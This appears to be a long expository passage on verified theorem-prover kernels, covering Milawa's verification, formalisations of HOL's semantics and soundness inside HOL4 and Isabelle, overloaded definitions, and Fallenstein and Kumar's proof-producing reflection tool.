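The theorem removes the need to trust the Common Lisp system, or to trust Milawa's logic and kernel on the basis of careful reading. It requires trust in HOL4 instead, which runs on an unverified ML system. This helps because HOL4 and Milawa are very different programs, so a bug that let HOL4 prove a false theorem about Milawa would not by itself make Milawa accept anything false.

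The verification found no way to prove a falsehood in Milawa, but it did find two minor bugs. The initial table of argument counts had an omission, and the kernel could accept definitions with malformed parameter lists. Neither bug appeared to make a false formula provable, though the malformed lists could probably have caused undefined behaviour on a Common Lisp system.

Both bugs were in the main text of Davis's dissertation, and many careful people had read that text and the code. So the social process that Davis originally relied on did not catch every mistake, even in a short program written to be obviously correct. These mistakes were harmless, as far as anyone can tell, but only the formal proof established that no harmful ones were left in the kernel.

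Myreen and Davis then looked for additions that would not disturb the finished proof. They gave the kernel a command that evaluates a function by running it and records the result as a theorem. They also proved that the kernel could soundly accept a recursive function without a termination proof if every recursive call is the last thing the function does. They left this feature out because a kernel that might run forever would have complicated the top-level theorem.

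Milawa and Jitawa together took about four person-years. Davis and Myreen expected the same work on a mainstream prover to be considerably harder. ACL2's kernel is much larger and bears little relation to its logic, and provers such as HOL4 and HOL Light run on elaborate ML systems. The logic is a further difficulty. HOL is stronger than Milawa's logic, but proving HOL itself sound, as the developers of the later prover Candle set out to do, requires assumptions stronger than HOL.

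## Higher-order logic defined and proved sound inside a higher-order logic prover

HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's, but a prover based on higher-order logic (HOL) has no such advantage when the logic under study is HOL itself. Several groups have nevertheless defined HOL inside a HOL prover and proved it sound there. This work involves two copies of the logic. Inner HOL is the logic under study, whose types, terms and proofs are data. Outer HOL is the logic in which the prover reasons about that data.

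### Types, terms, rules and axioms

Every HOL term has a type. The basic types are bool, the type of truth values, and ind, the type of individuals. For any types σ and τ there is a type σ → τ of functions from σ to τ, and a type variable such as α stands for an arbitrary type. A term is a variable, a constant, an application f x of a function to an argument, or an abstraction λx. t, the function that maps x to t. Formulas are terms of type bool, and a predicate is a function into bool.

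A sequent Γ ⊢ p means that the formula p follows from the set of hypotheses Γ. HOL Light derives sequents with ten rules, a different set from the eight used by the older HOL system.

| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| REFL | – | ⊢ t = t |
| TRANS | Γ ⊢ s = t and Δ ⊢ t = u | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ s = u |
| MK_COMB | Γ ⊢ s = t and Δ ⊢ u = v | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ s u = t v |
| ABS | Γ ⊢ s = t, with x not free in Γ | Γ ⊢ (λx. s) = (λx. t) |
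| BETA | – | ⊢ (λx. t) x = t |
| ASSUME | – | {p} ⊢ p |
| EQ_MP | Γ ⊢ p = q and Δ ⊢ p | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ q |
| DEDUCT_ANTISYM | Γ ⊢ p and Δ ⊢ q | (Γ − {q}) ∪ (Δ − {p}) ⊢ p = q |
| INST | Γ ⊢ p | the same sequent with terms in place of free variables |
| INST_TYPE | Γ ⊢ p | the same sequent with types in place of type variables |

Most of the rules are about equality because HOL Light defines the other logical symbols from it. It defines ⊤ (true) as (λp. p) = (λp. p), which REFL proves. It defines ∀x. P x as P = (λx. ⊤), and ⊥ (false) as ∀p. p.

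HOL Light then adds three axioms. Extensionality identifies λx. t x with t. Choice provides an operator ε that picks an element satisfying a predicate, so if P x holds for some x, then P (ε P) holds. The axiom of infinity, the only one that mentions ind, states that some function from ind to ind is injective but not surjective. The successor function on the natural numbers has both properties, but no function from a finite set to itself does.

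### Harrison's two consistency proofs

In 2006 Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, set out to verify HOL Light's logic and most of its kernel. A prover with a stronger logic, such as the set-theoretic system Mizar, would have been the obvious tool, but he used HOL Light because he knew it best. Because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a consistency proof for HOL within HOL itself, he had to strengthen outer HOL or weaken inner HOL, and he did each in turn:

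- HOL with an extra axiom I proves that full HOL is consistent.
- Ordinary HOL proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.

Both proofs interpret inner HOL in a universe of sets, whose required size depends on whether inner HOL includes the axiom of infinity. Without that axiom, ind can be a set with one element. Bool has two elements, and σ → τ is the set of all functions from σ to τ, so every type is finite and a countable universe can contain them all.

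With the axiom of infinity, ind must be infinite, say ℕ. Then ind → bool is as large as the power set ℘(ℕ), (ind → bool) → bool is as large as ℘(℘(ℕ)), and so on. Outer HOL can form each of these types, but it cannot prove that any single type is large enough to contain them all. Axiom I provides such a type, which is strictly larger than ℕ and strictly larger than the power set of any smaller set. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) proves that a set of this size exists, so Axiom I goes beyond HOL but not beyond standard mathematics.

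A countable universe has the same closure property, since the power set of a finite set is finite. Harrison could therefore use almost the same proof script for both results. The scripts differ only in how they treat ind and, at the end, the axiom of infinity.

The result about the weaker logic is more useful than it may look. Almost all implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives, Harrison observes, have involved the renaming of variables, and such bugs lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. Type instantiation shows how. HOL treats x:α and x:bool as different variables although they share a name, so λx:bool. (x:α) is a constant function that ignores its argument. If a kernel carelessly replaces α by bool, it turns this into λx:bool. (x:bool), the identity function, and a contradiction follows:

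1. By BETA and INST, ⊢ (λx:bool. (x:α)) y = (x:α).
2. Careless instantiation of α gives ⊢ (λx:bool. x) y = x, where every variable now has type bool.
3. The left side equals y, so ⊢ y = x for any two truth values. Taking ⊤ for y and ⊥ for x gives ⊢ ⊤ = ⊥.

HOL Light prevents this by renaming the bound variable when it detects a clash. The function that does this is the most intricate in the kernel, and Harrison was pleased to have finally convinced himself that it was correct.

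Harrison's model of the kernel was not exact. He transcribed the OCaml code into mathematical functions, with a tagged return value in place of exceptions, and left out shortcuts that compare pointers. The model also left out OCaml's mutable strings, which weaken the protection of HOL Light's terms and types. Using HOL Light to verify itself is circular, but a tool by Steven Obua offered a check by replaying HOL Light's proofs in Isabelle/HOL. The largest omission was the rules for defining new constants and types. Harrison treated ⊥ and the other logical symbols as abbreviations in outer HOL, although the real prover defines them as constants.

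### A universe of sets as an assumption

Ramana Kumar, Rob Arthan, Magnus Myreen and Scott Owens extended Harrison's work to definitions, using HOL4 to reason about HOL Light's rules. They published a first version in 2014 as *HOL with Definitions*, then a fuller revision as *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*. They also wrote a verified kernel in the programming language CakeML, and later work on the prover Candle extended the verification to machine code.

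Kumar and colleagues did not want to add an axiom to HOL4, so they made the universe of sets a parameter. It is a type variable U together with a relation mem on U, where mem a x means that a is a member of x. A predicate, is_set_theory, requires five properties of mem:

- two sets with the same members are equal;
- for any set x and property P, there is a set of the members of x that have P;
- every set has a power set;
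- every set of sets has a union;
- for any a and b there is a set whose members are exactly a and b.

These are Zermelo's axioms without infinity and choice. Choice follows from the choice operator of outer HOL, which can select the elements. The existence of an infinite set is a separate assumption, and each theorem lists the assumptions it needs.

HOL4 can prove that the five properties are satisfiable by treating natural numbers as sets, where n is a member of m if the binary digit of m for 2ⁿ is 1. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so it represents the set {0, 2}. These sets are all finite. HOL4 cannot construct a universe that also has an infinite set, because together with the theorems below, this would give a proof in HOL that HOL is consistent. A later HOL4 project uses a large-cardinal axiom to discharge the assumption that such a universe exists.

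Kumar and colleagues kept U arbitrary, so that the assumption of an infinite set can be neither proved nor refuted. If they had fixed U to be the natural numbers, the assumption would have been provably false, and every theorem that used it would have been trivially true.

### What a sequent means and why the rules are sound

In this semantics, which follows the informal one by Pitts, every type denotes a non-empty set and every term an element of the set for its type. An interpretation gives the meaning of the constants and type operators, and a valuation gives the meaning of the variables and type variables. Kumar and colleagues compute the meaning ⟦t⟧ of a term by recursion:

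- ⟦x⟧ is the value that the valuation assigns to x;
- ⟦c⟧ is the value that the interpretation assigns to the constant c at the type in question;
- ⟦f a⟧ is the set-theoretic function ⟦f⟧ applied to ⟦a⟧;
- ⟦λx:σ. t⟧ is the function that maps each element m of ⟦σ⟧ to the value of t when x has the value m.

The semantics allows only standard interpretations, in which bool denotes a fixed two-element set, σ → τ denotes the set of all functions from ⟦σ⟧ to ⟦τ⟧, and = denotes actual equality.

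A theory T consists of a signature, which lists the available constants and type operators, and a set of axioms. A model of T is a standard interpretation that makes its axioms true. The sequent Γ ⊢ p is valid in T, written Γ ⊨ p, if in every model of T, every valuation that makes all of Γ true also makes p true. The soundness theorem is:

If is_set_theory(mem), then for every T, Γ and p, if Γ ⊢ p is derivable in T, then Γ ⊨ p in T.

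The proof is by induction on the derivation, with one case for each rule. In the EQ_MP case, the induction hypotheses are Γ ⊨ p = q and Δ ⊨ p′, where p′ is p up to the names of bound variables. Take any model and any valuation that makes all of Γ ∪ Δ true.

1. Since Γ ⊨ p = q, the term p = q denotes true. The interpretation is standard, so ⟦p⟧ and ⟦q⟧ are the same element.
2. Since Δ ⊨ p′, ⟦p′⟧ is true.
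3. Renaming bound variables does not change the meaning of a term, so ⟦p⟧ is true.
4. Hence ⟦q⟧ is true, and Γ ∪ Δ ⊨ q.

INST_TYPE is harder to prove sound. The proof needs a lemma that instantiating the type variables in a term has the same effect as leaving the term alone and changing the valuation. A kernel that turns the constant function above into the identity violates this lemma. Harrison's proof of the lemma took 377 lines. Kumar and colleagues moved the argument about clashing names to terms without variable names, in which a number links each bound variable to its λ. This cut the main lemma to 47 lines, and the argument about names took another 166.

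Soundness does not imply consistency. If a theory has no model, every sequent is valid in it and the soundness theorem holds trivially. For example, HOL with the axiom of infinity has no model when all sets in the universe are finite. A consistency proof also has to show that a model exists and that one still exists after every definition the user makes.

### Definitions

A new definition adds an axiom to the theory, and HOL's designers have not always chosen the right conditions for accepting one. Early versions of HOL, Harrison reports, allowed type variables on the right side of a definition that did not occur in the constant's type. With such a rule, one could define a constant c of type bool by

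c = (∀x:α. ∀y:α. x = y).

Instantiating α with a one-element type makes the right side true, so c = ⊤. Instantiating α with bool makes the right side false, so c = ⊥. Since c contains no α, it is the same constant in both equations, so ⊤ = ⊥. Arthan explained on the Isabelle mailing list that, as he understood it, Isabelle/HOL never had this fault because it was first implemented after the fault was known.

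In Kumar and colleagues' formalisation, a context records the history of a theory as a list of updates. An update can define a type, specify constants, declare a new type or a new constant without defining it, or assert an axiom. They call an update sound if every model of the old theory extends to a model of the new one that agrees with it on all old symbols. Asserting an axiom is not sound in general, but they proved the other four kinds of update sound.

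To define a type, the user gives a predicate on an existing type and a theorem that some element satisfies it. The model interprets the new type as the subset of elements that satisfy the predicate, which the theorem guarantees is not empty. Two new constants convert between the old type and the new one. The argument is simple, but it took about 400 lines because one update introduces a type, two constants and two axioms.

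For constants, they verified a more general rule that Arthan had designed. From a theorem

{x₁ = t₁, …, xₙ = tₙ} ⊢ p

the rule introduces constants c₁, …, cₙ and one axiom, p with cᵢ in place of each xᵢ. The terms tᵢ are witnesses, and they do not appear in the axiom unless p mentions them. For example, {x = 3} ⊢ x > 2 yields a constant c with the axiom c > 2, and nobody can then prove c = 3. Taking x = t for p gives an ordinary definition c = t.

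HOL's older rule, described in the manual page for *Definition.new_specification*, starts instead from a theorem ∃x₁ … xₙ. p, so a development that defines ∃ as a constant cannot use the rule until ∃ is defined. The older rule also requires each new constant's type to contain all the type variables in the whole statement, whereas Arthan's rule requires only that the type of each witness tᵢ contain that witness's type variables. HOL4 has adopted Arthan's rule, and the manual page for *Definition.gen_new_specification* lists this condition.

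The soundness proof starts from a model of the old theory and interprets each cᵢ as ⟦tᵢ⟧. The new axiom then has the same meaning as p under a valuation that gives each xᵢ the value ⟦tᵢ⟧. This valuation makes the hypotheses xᵢ = tᵢ true, and the input theorem is valid by the soundness theorem, so p is true. The side conditions ensure that each ⟦tᵢ⟧ is a single well-defined value. The witnesses have no free variables, so their values do not depend on the valuation of variables. The condition on type variables excludes the faulty definition above, which would require the constant to be both true and false.

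The 2014 version used a variant of HOL by Freek Wiedijk in which the syntax of each constant includes its definition. This tied the constant's meaning to its witness. When definitions are kept in a separate context, a model may interpret c in the example as any number above 2.

Since each update preserves the existence of a model, so does any sequence of updates. Start with the context that contains HOL Light's logical symbols and its three axioms. The consistency theorem is:

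If is_set_theory(mem) and U contains an infinite set, then every context that extends this one without asserting new axioms is consistent.

"Consistent" here means that the theory proves x = x but not x = y, for variables x and y of type bool. If it proved x = y, then by soundness x and y would be equal in every model under every valuation, but they differ when x is true and y is false.

For contexts without the axiom of infinity, is_set_theory(mem) is a sufficient assumption. The universe of binary numbers satisfies it, so HOL4 proves this version without the assumption. Kumar and colleagues regard this proof as fairly convincing evidence that they defined the semantics correctly, which is not trivial to do. They found several errors in an earlier formal semantics for ProofPower, another HOL prover, whose developers had written the definitions without proving anything about them. Arthan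 has since corrected these errors.

### Overloaded definitions in Isabelle/HOL

None of this yet covered Isabelle/HOL, which lets users define one constant several times at different types. For example, a user can define 0 separately for numbers and for matrices. Isabelle needs this for type classes, which group types that support the same operations. Each definition may look harmless while several together are contradictory. Declare a constant c of type α without defining it. Define a type D as the subset of bool whose elements are ⊤ and c:bool. Then define c at type bool by

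(c:bool) = ¬(∀x:D. ∀y:D. x = y),

which makes c true exactly when D has more than one element. If c is true, D contains only ⊤, so c is false. If c is false, D has two elements, so c is true. A check that follows only constants from one definition to the next would miss this loop, because it passes through a type.

Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu found conditions that exclude such cases and proved on paper that they suffice. No two definitions of a constant may apply at the same type, and following definitions to the constants and types they depend on must always come to an end. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach (2020), in *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, checked the argument in HOL4, building on the formalisation by Kumar and colleagues. They constructed the whole model at once, by recursion along the dependencies between definitions, because a later overload can change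 the meaning of an earlier constant or even a type, so a model cannot be extended one update at a time. This part of the proof takes about 5,500 lines. The resulting consistency theorem has the same two assumptions as before, is_set_theory and an infinite set.

Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach found two repairable mistakes in Kunčar and Popescu's paper proof. One was that the proof replaced type variables by concrete types before assigning values to variables. When α becomes bool, x:α and x:bool then receive the same value, and the proof for the ABS rule fails. A kernel has to avoid the same confusion when it instantiates types. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach repaired the proof by keeping the original types on the variables.

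The other mistake was in a lemma about dependencies. The dependency relation tracked only the types that remain after stripping away bool and function arrows. The lemma was true only if stripping a type gave the same result before and after replacing its type variables. But if α becomes D → D, stripping first gives D → D, while stripping afterwards gives D. The relation therefore missed some dependencies, and the recursion that builds the model might not have terminated. Adding the missing dependencies fixed this. Popescu had independently found the same problem and proposed a different repair. Neither mistake is a contradiction in Isabelle/HOL, the most widely used HOL prover, but both had been in its consistency argument since publication.

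A real kernel needs an algorithm for deciding whether dependencies terminate, and the 2020 proof did not give one. In *A Verified Cyclicity Checker*, Gengelbach and Åman Pohjola (2022) supplied one for a restricted form of overloading. They proved that non-terminating definitions of this kind always have a cyclic shape that a program can detect. They ran the checker on parts of Isabelle/HOL's main library and added it to a verified kernel, the first for HOL with overloaded definitions. An earlier paper, *Mechanisation of Model-theoretic Conservative Extension for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (Gengelbach, Åman Pohjola and Weber, 2021), studied which symbols a new definition leaves unaffected. The 2020 formalisation does not include Isabelle's type classes or its meta-logic, the small logic in which Isabelle states the rules of HOL.

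### Where infinity becomes too strong

In *HOL in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) returned to Harrison's division with a different semantics. They formalised Church's type theory, the core of HOL without type variables, in Isabelle/HOL. They used Leon Henkin's models, which need not include every function in a function type. This let them prove soundness and also completeness, meaning that every formula true in all such models has a proof.

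Benzmüller and Kirchner compare two ways of requiring infinitely many individuals. One is an infinite list of sentences, "there are at least n individuals" for each n. Plain Isabelle/HOL proves this list consistent, because a derivation of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the sentences, and those are all true in a sufficiently large finite model. The other is the single axiom that some function on the individuals is injective but not surjective. This axiom has no finite model, and to prove it consistent they needed a universe axiom like Harrison's. They also give a classical argument, which they have not formalised, that plain Isabelle/HOL cannot prove the logic extended with infinity and choice consistent.

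The axiom of infinity implies every sentence on the list, but the converse fails in a Henkin model that has infinitely many individuals and lacks the functions that would make the axiom true. The universe axiom is needed only to prove the axiom of infinity consistent. Given that consistency, plain Isabelle/HOL is enough to build a countable Henkin model of it. The formalized logic has no type variables, so problems with type instantiation and overloading do not arise.

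## Proof-producing reflection in HOL4: from "provable" to "true"

By the soundness theorem of the previous section, every formula provable in inner HOL denotes the element True of U in every model. But a HOL4 user reasoning about numbers wants a theorem about the numbers of outer HOL. Soundness alone doesn't provide one, because nothing yet connects the constant named "Suc" in a quoted formula with outer HOL's successor function Suc.

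Fallenstein and Kumar's *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (2015) presents a HOL4 tool that takes a formula φ and produces a theorem of the form "if ⌜φ⌝ is provable, then φ", assuming that U is large enough. Benja Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI, and Ramana Kumar had helped formalise HOL in HOL4.

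Fallenstein and Kumar choose one particular model of inner HOL, in which every type and constant that φ mentions has the same meaning as in outer HOL. They call this model reflective, and most of their work goes into building it. Soundness applies to every model, including this one. If a constant c is specified only by c > 2, another model may interpret c as 7 even if the outer c is an even number, and "c is even" would then be false in the model and true outside it.

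### The example and its quotation

Their example uses a two-place predicate on natural numbers:

Safe t v ⇔ v ≠ Suc t

The name Safe comes from their later application to systems that replace themselves, but any predicate would do. The formula φ is ∀t. Safe t 0, which means that 0 is not the successor of any number. HOL4 can prove φ directly, without reflection, but φ contains a user-defined constant, a quantifier and a user-defined type (HOL defines the natural numbers, num, from the type ind).

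Quotation is the easy part. A function written in ML, the language in which HOL4 is programmed, walks over φ and builds the corresponding piece of data:

Comb (Const "!" …) (Abs (Var "t" num) (Comb (Comb (Const "Safe" …) (Var "t" num)) (Const "0" num)))

Comb stands for application and Abs for abstraction, "!" is the name of ∀, and the dots replace the types of the constants.

### Embedding outer values in the universe

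To compare the meaning of ⌜φ⌝ with φ, one needs a map from the values of outer HOL to elements of U. Fallenstein and Kumar use a single polymorphic constant for this, to_inner, of type α → U. Taking num for α gives a map on numbers, taking lists of numbers gives another, and so on. It does not matter which element of U represents the number 4. The map only has to be faithful, which they define as follows:

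wf_to_inner f ⇔ there is a set x in U such that f is a bijection between all values of type α and the members of x

So different values must go to different elements, and the elements used must be exactly the members of some set, which can then serve as the meaning of the type. The choice operator ε picks a map with this property:

to_inner ty = tag ty ∘ (εf. wf_to_inner f)

If no such map exists, ε still returns a function, but we can't prove anything useful about it. The theorems below therefore assume wf_to_inner for each type involved until the tool can prove it.

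The argument ty is the quoted type, and tag ty marks every element with that type, so that values of different types never share an element of U. This is necessary because, in the semantics of Kumar and colleagues, the meaning of a polymorphic constant depends on the sets that its type variables denote, not on the names of the types. Numbers and lists of numbers are both countably infinite, so without tags a single set might represent both. The operator ε would then have the same meaning at both types, although the two outer functions it should match may pick different elements.

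Two kinds of type get special treatment, because the semantics of HOL fixes what they denote. A truth value goes to True or False, the members of the fixed two-element set. A function f goes to the set-theoretic function that decodes its argument, applies f and encodes the result:

fun_to_inner in_a in_b f = the function that maps x to in_b (f (in_a⁻¹ x))

Here in_a and in_b are the embeddings for the argument and result types. For example, Suc becomes the function on sets that takes the element for 4 to the element for 5.

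No embedding can exist for U itself, because it would put the elements of U in bijection with the members of one set x in U. But U contains the power set of x, whose members are also elements of U and, by Cantor's theorem, outnumber the members of x. The tool therefore cannot handle a formula that mentions U or any type built from it.

### A certificate for each term

The central theorem for a term t is that the quoted term denotes the embedded value of t, or ⟦⌜t⌝⟧ = to_inner t. Fallenstein and Kumar call it a certificate theorem. For Suc x, the tool first proves it under five kinds of assumption:

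- U satisfies the axioms in is_set_theory, and the inner signature and interpretation meet some basic conditions;
- to_inner is faithful at the type num;
- the inner signature contains the type num and a constant Suc of type num → num;
- the interpretation gives num and Suc their embedded versions;
- the valuation gives the variable x the element to_inner x.

The tool builds such theorems from the leaves of a term upwards, as the meaning function ⟦ ⟧ does. Suppose it already has certificates for a function f and an argument a. Then the meaning of the quoted application is

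(fun_to_inner in_a in_b f) applied to (in_a a) = in_b (f (in_a⁻¹ (in_a a))) = in_b (f a).

The last equation holds because a faithful embedding can be undone. Fallenstein and Kumar proved this step as a general theorem, which the tool instantiates at every application. An abstraction λt. b also requires a proof that the set that the variable's type denotes contains exactly the embedded numbers, because the abstraction's meaning is a function on that whole set. A second recursive algorithm, which walks over types, produces this proof.

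For ∀t. Safe t 0 the steps are:

| Quoted term | What it denotes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | the embedded predicate Safe | assumption about the interpretation |
| t | the embedded number t | assumption about the valuation |
| 0 | the embedded number 0 | assumption about the interpretation |
| Safe t | the embedded function Safe t | application |
| Safe t 0 | True if Safe t 0 holds, otherwise False | application |
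| λt. Safe t 0 | the embedded predicate λt. Safe t 0 | abstraction |
| ∀ | the embedded quantifier over numbers | assumption about the interpretation |
| ∀t. Safe t 0 | True if ∀t. Safe t 0 holds, otherwise False | application |

Nothing in the table depends on whether φ is true. The same steps work for the formula ∀t. Safe t 1, which is false because 1 is the successor of 0. The certificate then implies that the quoted formula denotes False.

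Nobody has to trust the program that does this, because it produces a proof of each certificate, which HOL4's kernel checks. If the program misquoted a term, so that the quotation had a different meaning, the proof would fail.

Fallenstein and Kumar compare their algorithm to an earlier one by Myreen and Owens (2014), in *Proof-producing translation of higher-order logic into pure and stateful ML*. That tool takes a function defined in HOL, such as one that sums a list, and produces a program in the language CakeML, along with a theorem relating the two. For the summing function, the theorem states that running the program on a list of numbers gives the same result as the HOL function. Like Fallenstein and Kumar's algorithm, the tool works from the parts of a term to the whole, but it relates a function in logic to the execution of a program.

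### Replaying the user's definitions

The certificate for φ still assumes that the inner versions of num, 0, Suc, Safe and ∀ have the right meanings. The second half of the tool constructs an interpretation in which they do.

The reflection tool needs a list of the definitions that led to the current state of the user's development. Theorem provers don't usually keep this list in a form one can reason about, so the user has to supply it, with some help from the tool. The tool then makes the same definitions in inner HOL, in the same order. The work of Kumar and colleagues guarantees that the resulting theory has some model. To make the inner constants match the outer ones, the tool starts from a model and changes it a finite number of times for each definition.

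A changed interpretation might no longer be a model, because a model must satisfy the axiom introduced with each definition. The argument for Safe is as follows.

1. The tool sets the meaning of the inner constant Safe to the embedded version of the outer predicate Safe.
2. The definition added the axiom ⌜Safe = (λt v. v ≠ Suc t)⌝ to the inner theory, and this must be true under the new interpretation.
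3. The tool runs the certificate algorithm on the axiom. The result is that the quoted axiom denotes True if the equation holds in outer HOL, and otherwise False.
4. The equation does hold in outer HOL, because it is the user's own definition. So the quoted axiom denotes True.

This also works for a constant specified only by c > 2. Outer HOL cannot prove which number c is, but it can prove c > 2, which is all step 4 requires.

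The argument doesn't extend to axioms that the user has simply asserted, and Fallenstein and Kumar's tool does not support them.

Polymorphic constants are harder to handle, because each has a separate meaning at every type. HOL formulas cannot quantify over types, so no formula can require that the inner ε match the outer ε at every type. The tool instead collects the finitely many type instances it needs for φ and constrains the interpretation only at those. According to MIRI's *New paper*, polymorphism was the most important difficulty that was not obvious from the earlier pen-and-paper theory.

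The tool must also prove that to_inner is faithful at each type. In outer HOL, every defined type corresponds to a subset of an older type, and the inner definition repeats this. If the values of the older type match the members of a set x in U, the values of the new type match the members of a subset of x, which U also contains. The tool can therefore reduce faithfulness at num to faithfulness at the type from which HOL defines it, and so on down to ind. The only remaining faithfulness assumptions are for ind and for any type variables in φ. Because ind is infinite, the set that represents it must be infinite too, so the assumption for ind also provides the infinite set that HOL's axiom of infinity requires.

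The choice operator ε has to be handled before the tool replays any definition. Its axiom doesn't determine which of several suitable elements ε picks, but the inner ε has to make the same choices as the outer one wherever φ depends on them. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore strengthened the earlier proof that the basic theory of HOL has a model, showing that it has a model satisfying any finite number of constraints on ε.

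The automation takes about 1,800 lines of ML, with about 1,000 lines of HOL4 proofs about constrained interpretations behind it.

### The reflection rule

Once the model is constructed, the certificate for φ = ∀t. Safe t 0 has only two hypotheses, is_set_theory(mem) and wf_to_inner for ind.

1. Suppose inner HOL, with the replayed definitions, proves ⌜φ⌝.
2. By soundness, ⌜φ⌝ denotes True in every model of the inner theory, including the reflective one.
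3. By the certificate, ⌜φ⌝ denotes True in the reflective model if φ holds, and otherwise False.
4. True and False are different elements of U, so φ holds.

Fallenstein and Kumar then replace the two hypotheses with conditions on the size of U. Write A ≺ B if there are strictly fewer values of type A than of type B. The final theorem is:

If U is strongly inaccessible, ind ≺ U, and inner HOL with the definition of Safe proves ⌜∀t. Safe t 0⌝, then ∀t. Safe t 0 holds.

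To conclude φ from this theorem, one needs a proof in outer HOL that an inner proof of ⌜φ⌝ exists, and a type U of the required size. If φ contains a type variable α, the theorem also assumes α ≺ U. Instantiating α with U would require U ≺ U, which is impossible, so the ban on mentioning U also applies to the final rule.

The rule also implies that inner HOL does not prove the quotation of ∀t. Safe t 1, because outer HOL refutes that formula. An inconsistent theory proves every formula, so inner HOL is consistent if a strongly inaccessible U exists.

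### How large the universe has to be

"Strongly inaccessible" is a standard notion from set theory that combines three conditions on the size of U. Below, a collection is any HOL predicate on U, and a small collection is one with fewer elements than U.

- U is uncountable.
- U is a strong limit, meaning that a small collection has fewer subcollections than U has elements.
- U is regular, meaning that the union of a small number of small collections is small.

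Fallenstein and Kumar proved that if U meets these conditions, there is a relation mem on U that satisfies is_set_theory, has an infinite set, and has a set for every small collection. The main lemma is that U has exactly as many elements as it has small collections. One can therefore assign each element x a small collection as its code, and let mem a x mean that a belongs to the collection assigned to x. The axioms then follow one by one:

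- Two elements with the same members are equal, because different elements have different collections.
- Any part of a small collection is small, so the subsets picked out by a property exist, and so do sets with one or two members.
- The strong-limit condition gives power sets, and regularity gives unions.
- Since U is uncountable, a countably infinite collection is small, which gives an infinite set.

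The binary-number universe from the previous section works in the same way, with finite collections as the small ones. The natural numbers are regular and a strong limit, and fail only the first condition.

The clause about small collections is the reason for the hypothesis ind ≺ U. If ind has fewer values than U, one can map them one-to-one into U. The image of this map is a small collection, so some set has exactly those elements as members, and the map is faithful in the sense of wf_to_inner.

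The assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists is stronger than necessary, as Fallenstein and Kumar acknowledge. Harrison's Axiom I requires only an uncountable strong limit cardinal, and the usual axioms of set theory prove that one exists. A strongly inaccessible cardinal must also be regular, and those axioms, if consistent, cannot prove that such a cardinal exists. Fallenstein and Kumar wanted to show that is_set_theory, which Kumar and colleagues had written, follows from a hypothesis that set theorists have long studied. This is evidence that the definition contains nothing odd. They left finding an exactly equivalent cardinal assumption to future work. The version with is_set_theory and wf_to_inner assumes less, since it requires no inaccessible cardinal.

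### Why some assumption has to stay

Outer HOL cannot prove the reflection rule for every φ without a hypothesis about U. If it could, its proof of the rule for the false formula ∀t. Safe t 1 would be a proof in HOL that HOL is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. By Löb's theorem, the hypothesis is needed for every φ that HOL cannot prove, which includes every case where the user would learn something new from the rule. It could be dropped for ∀t. Safe t 0, which HOL proves anyway.

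With the hypothesis, the rule is a theorem of HOL plus a large type, while the □ in it refers to proofs in HOL without that type. Löb's theorem does not apply because these are two different theories.

Repeating the step requires a further assumption, because the inner proof may use the ordinary axioms of HOL but may not assume that a strongly inaccessible type exists. Putting that assumption into the formula, by taking φ to be "if U is strongly inaccessible, then ψ", fails because φ then mentions U and the tool requires U ≺ U, which is impossible. With a different type variable V in the formula, the tool produces a theorem, but it concludes ψ only under the hypotheses that V and U are both strongly inaccessible and that V ≺ U. The inner proof assumes one large type and the outer theorem needs two, and each further level adds another. Model polymorphism, Fallenstein and Kumar's technique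 for systems that replace themselves repeatedly, assumes an infinite hierarchy of such types.

Other systems handle the same difficulty with a rule of inference. Allen, Constable, Howe and Aitken designed such a rule in 1990 for Nuprl, a prover based on type theory. It infers φ from "⌜φ⌝ is provable". Each use of the rule has a level, and the proof of ⌜φ⌝ may use the rule only at lower levels. This keeps the rule from justifying itself, much as the larger type does in HOL4.

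### One theorem for each formula

HOL cannot express the single theorem "for every φ, if ⌜φ⌝ is provable, then φ", because quotation is not a function inside the logic. A HOL function returns equal results for equal arguments, but the terms 1 + 1 and 2 are equal in HOL and have different quotations. The ML program can distinguish the two terms because it works on HOL4's terms from outside the logic.

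No single HOL theorem can state, for all pieces of syntax p, that "if p is provable, then p is true". Such a theorem would need a HOL function that takes each quoted formula to its truth value in outer HOL, and by Tarski's theorem no such function exists for the whole language. The meaning function ⟦ ⟧ comes close, but it is a function into U, and its own definition mentions U. The tool therefore excludes formulas about ⟦ ⟧, so nobody can use them to construct a sentence that asserts its own falsehood.

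The soundness theorem is proved once for all of inner HOL, and the tool connects it to outer HOL one formula at a time. No theorem guarantees that the tool will succeed on a given φ. If it fails, the user does not get the theorem she wanted, but the kernel checks the tool's output, so a failure cannot produce an invalid theorem.

Some generality is possible when a formula has a number as a parameter. Fallenstein and Kumar define a function in outer HOL that takes a number v to its quoted numeral, so that 1 becomes ⌜Suc 0⌝. This is a legitimate HOL function because its result depends only on the value of v. They insert the numeral into the quoted formula and obtain, under the same hypotheses about U:

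For every v, if inner HOL proves ⌜∀t. Safe t v⌝ with the numeral for v in place of v, then ∀t. Safe t v holds.

Logicians call this uniform reflection. It combines infinitely many theorems of the earlier kind, and it lets a program receive a proof about a value of v that was unknown when the reflection theorem was proved.

### Later use of the tool

Fallenstein and Kumar proposed a version of HOL that users could extend, as they can Milawa. They suggested that, instead of Milawa's fidelity claim, the system could require a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true in the semantics. They wanted to know how the two requirements compare in practice, but they had not built such a system.

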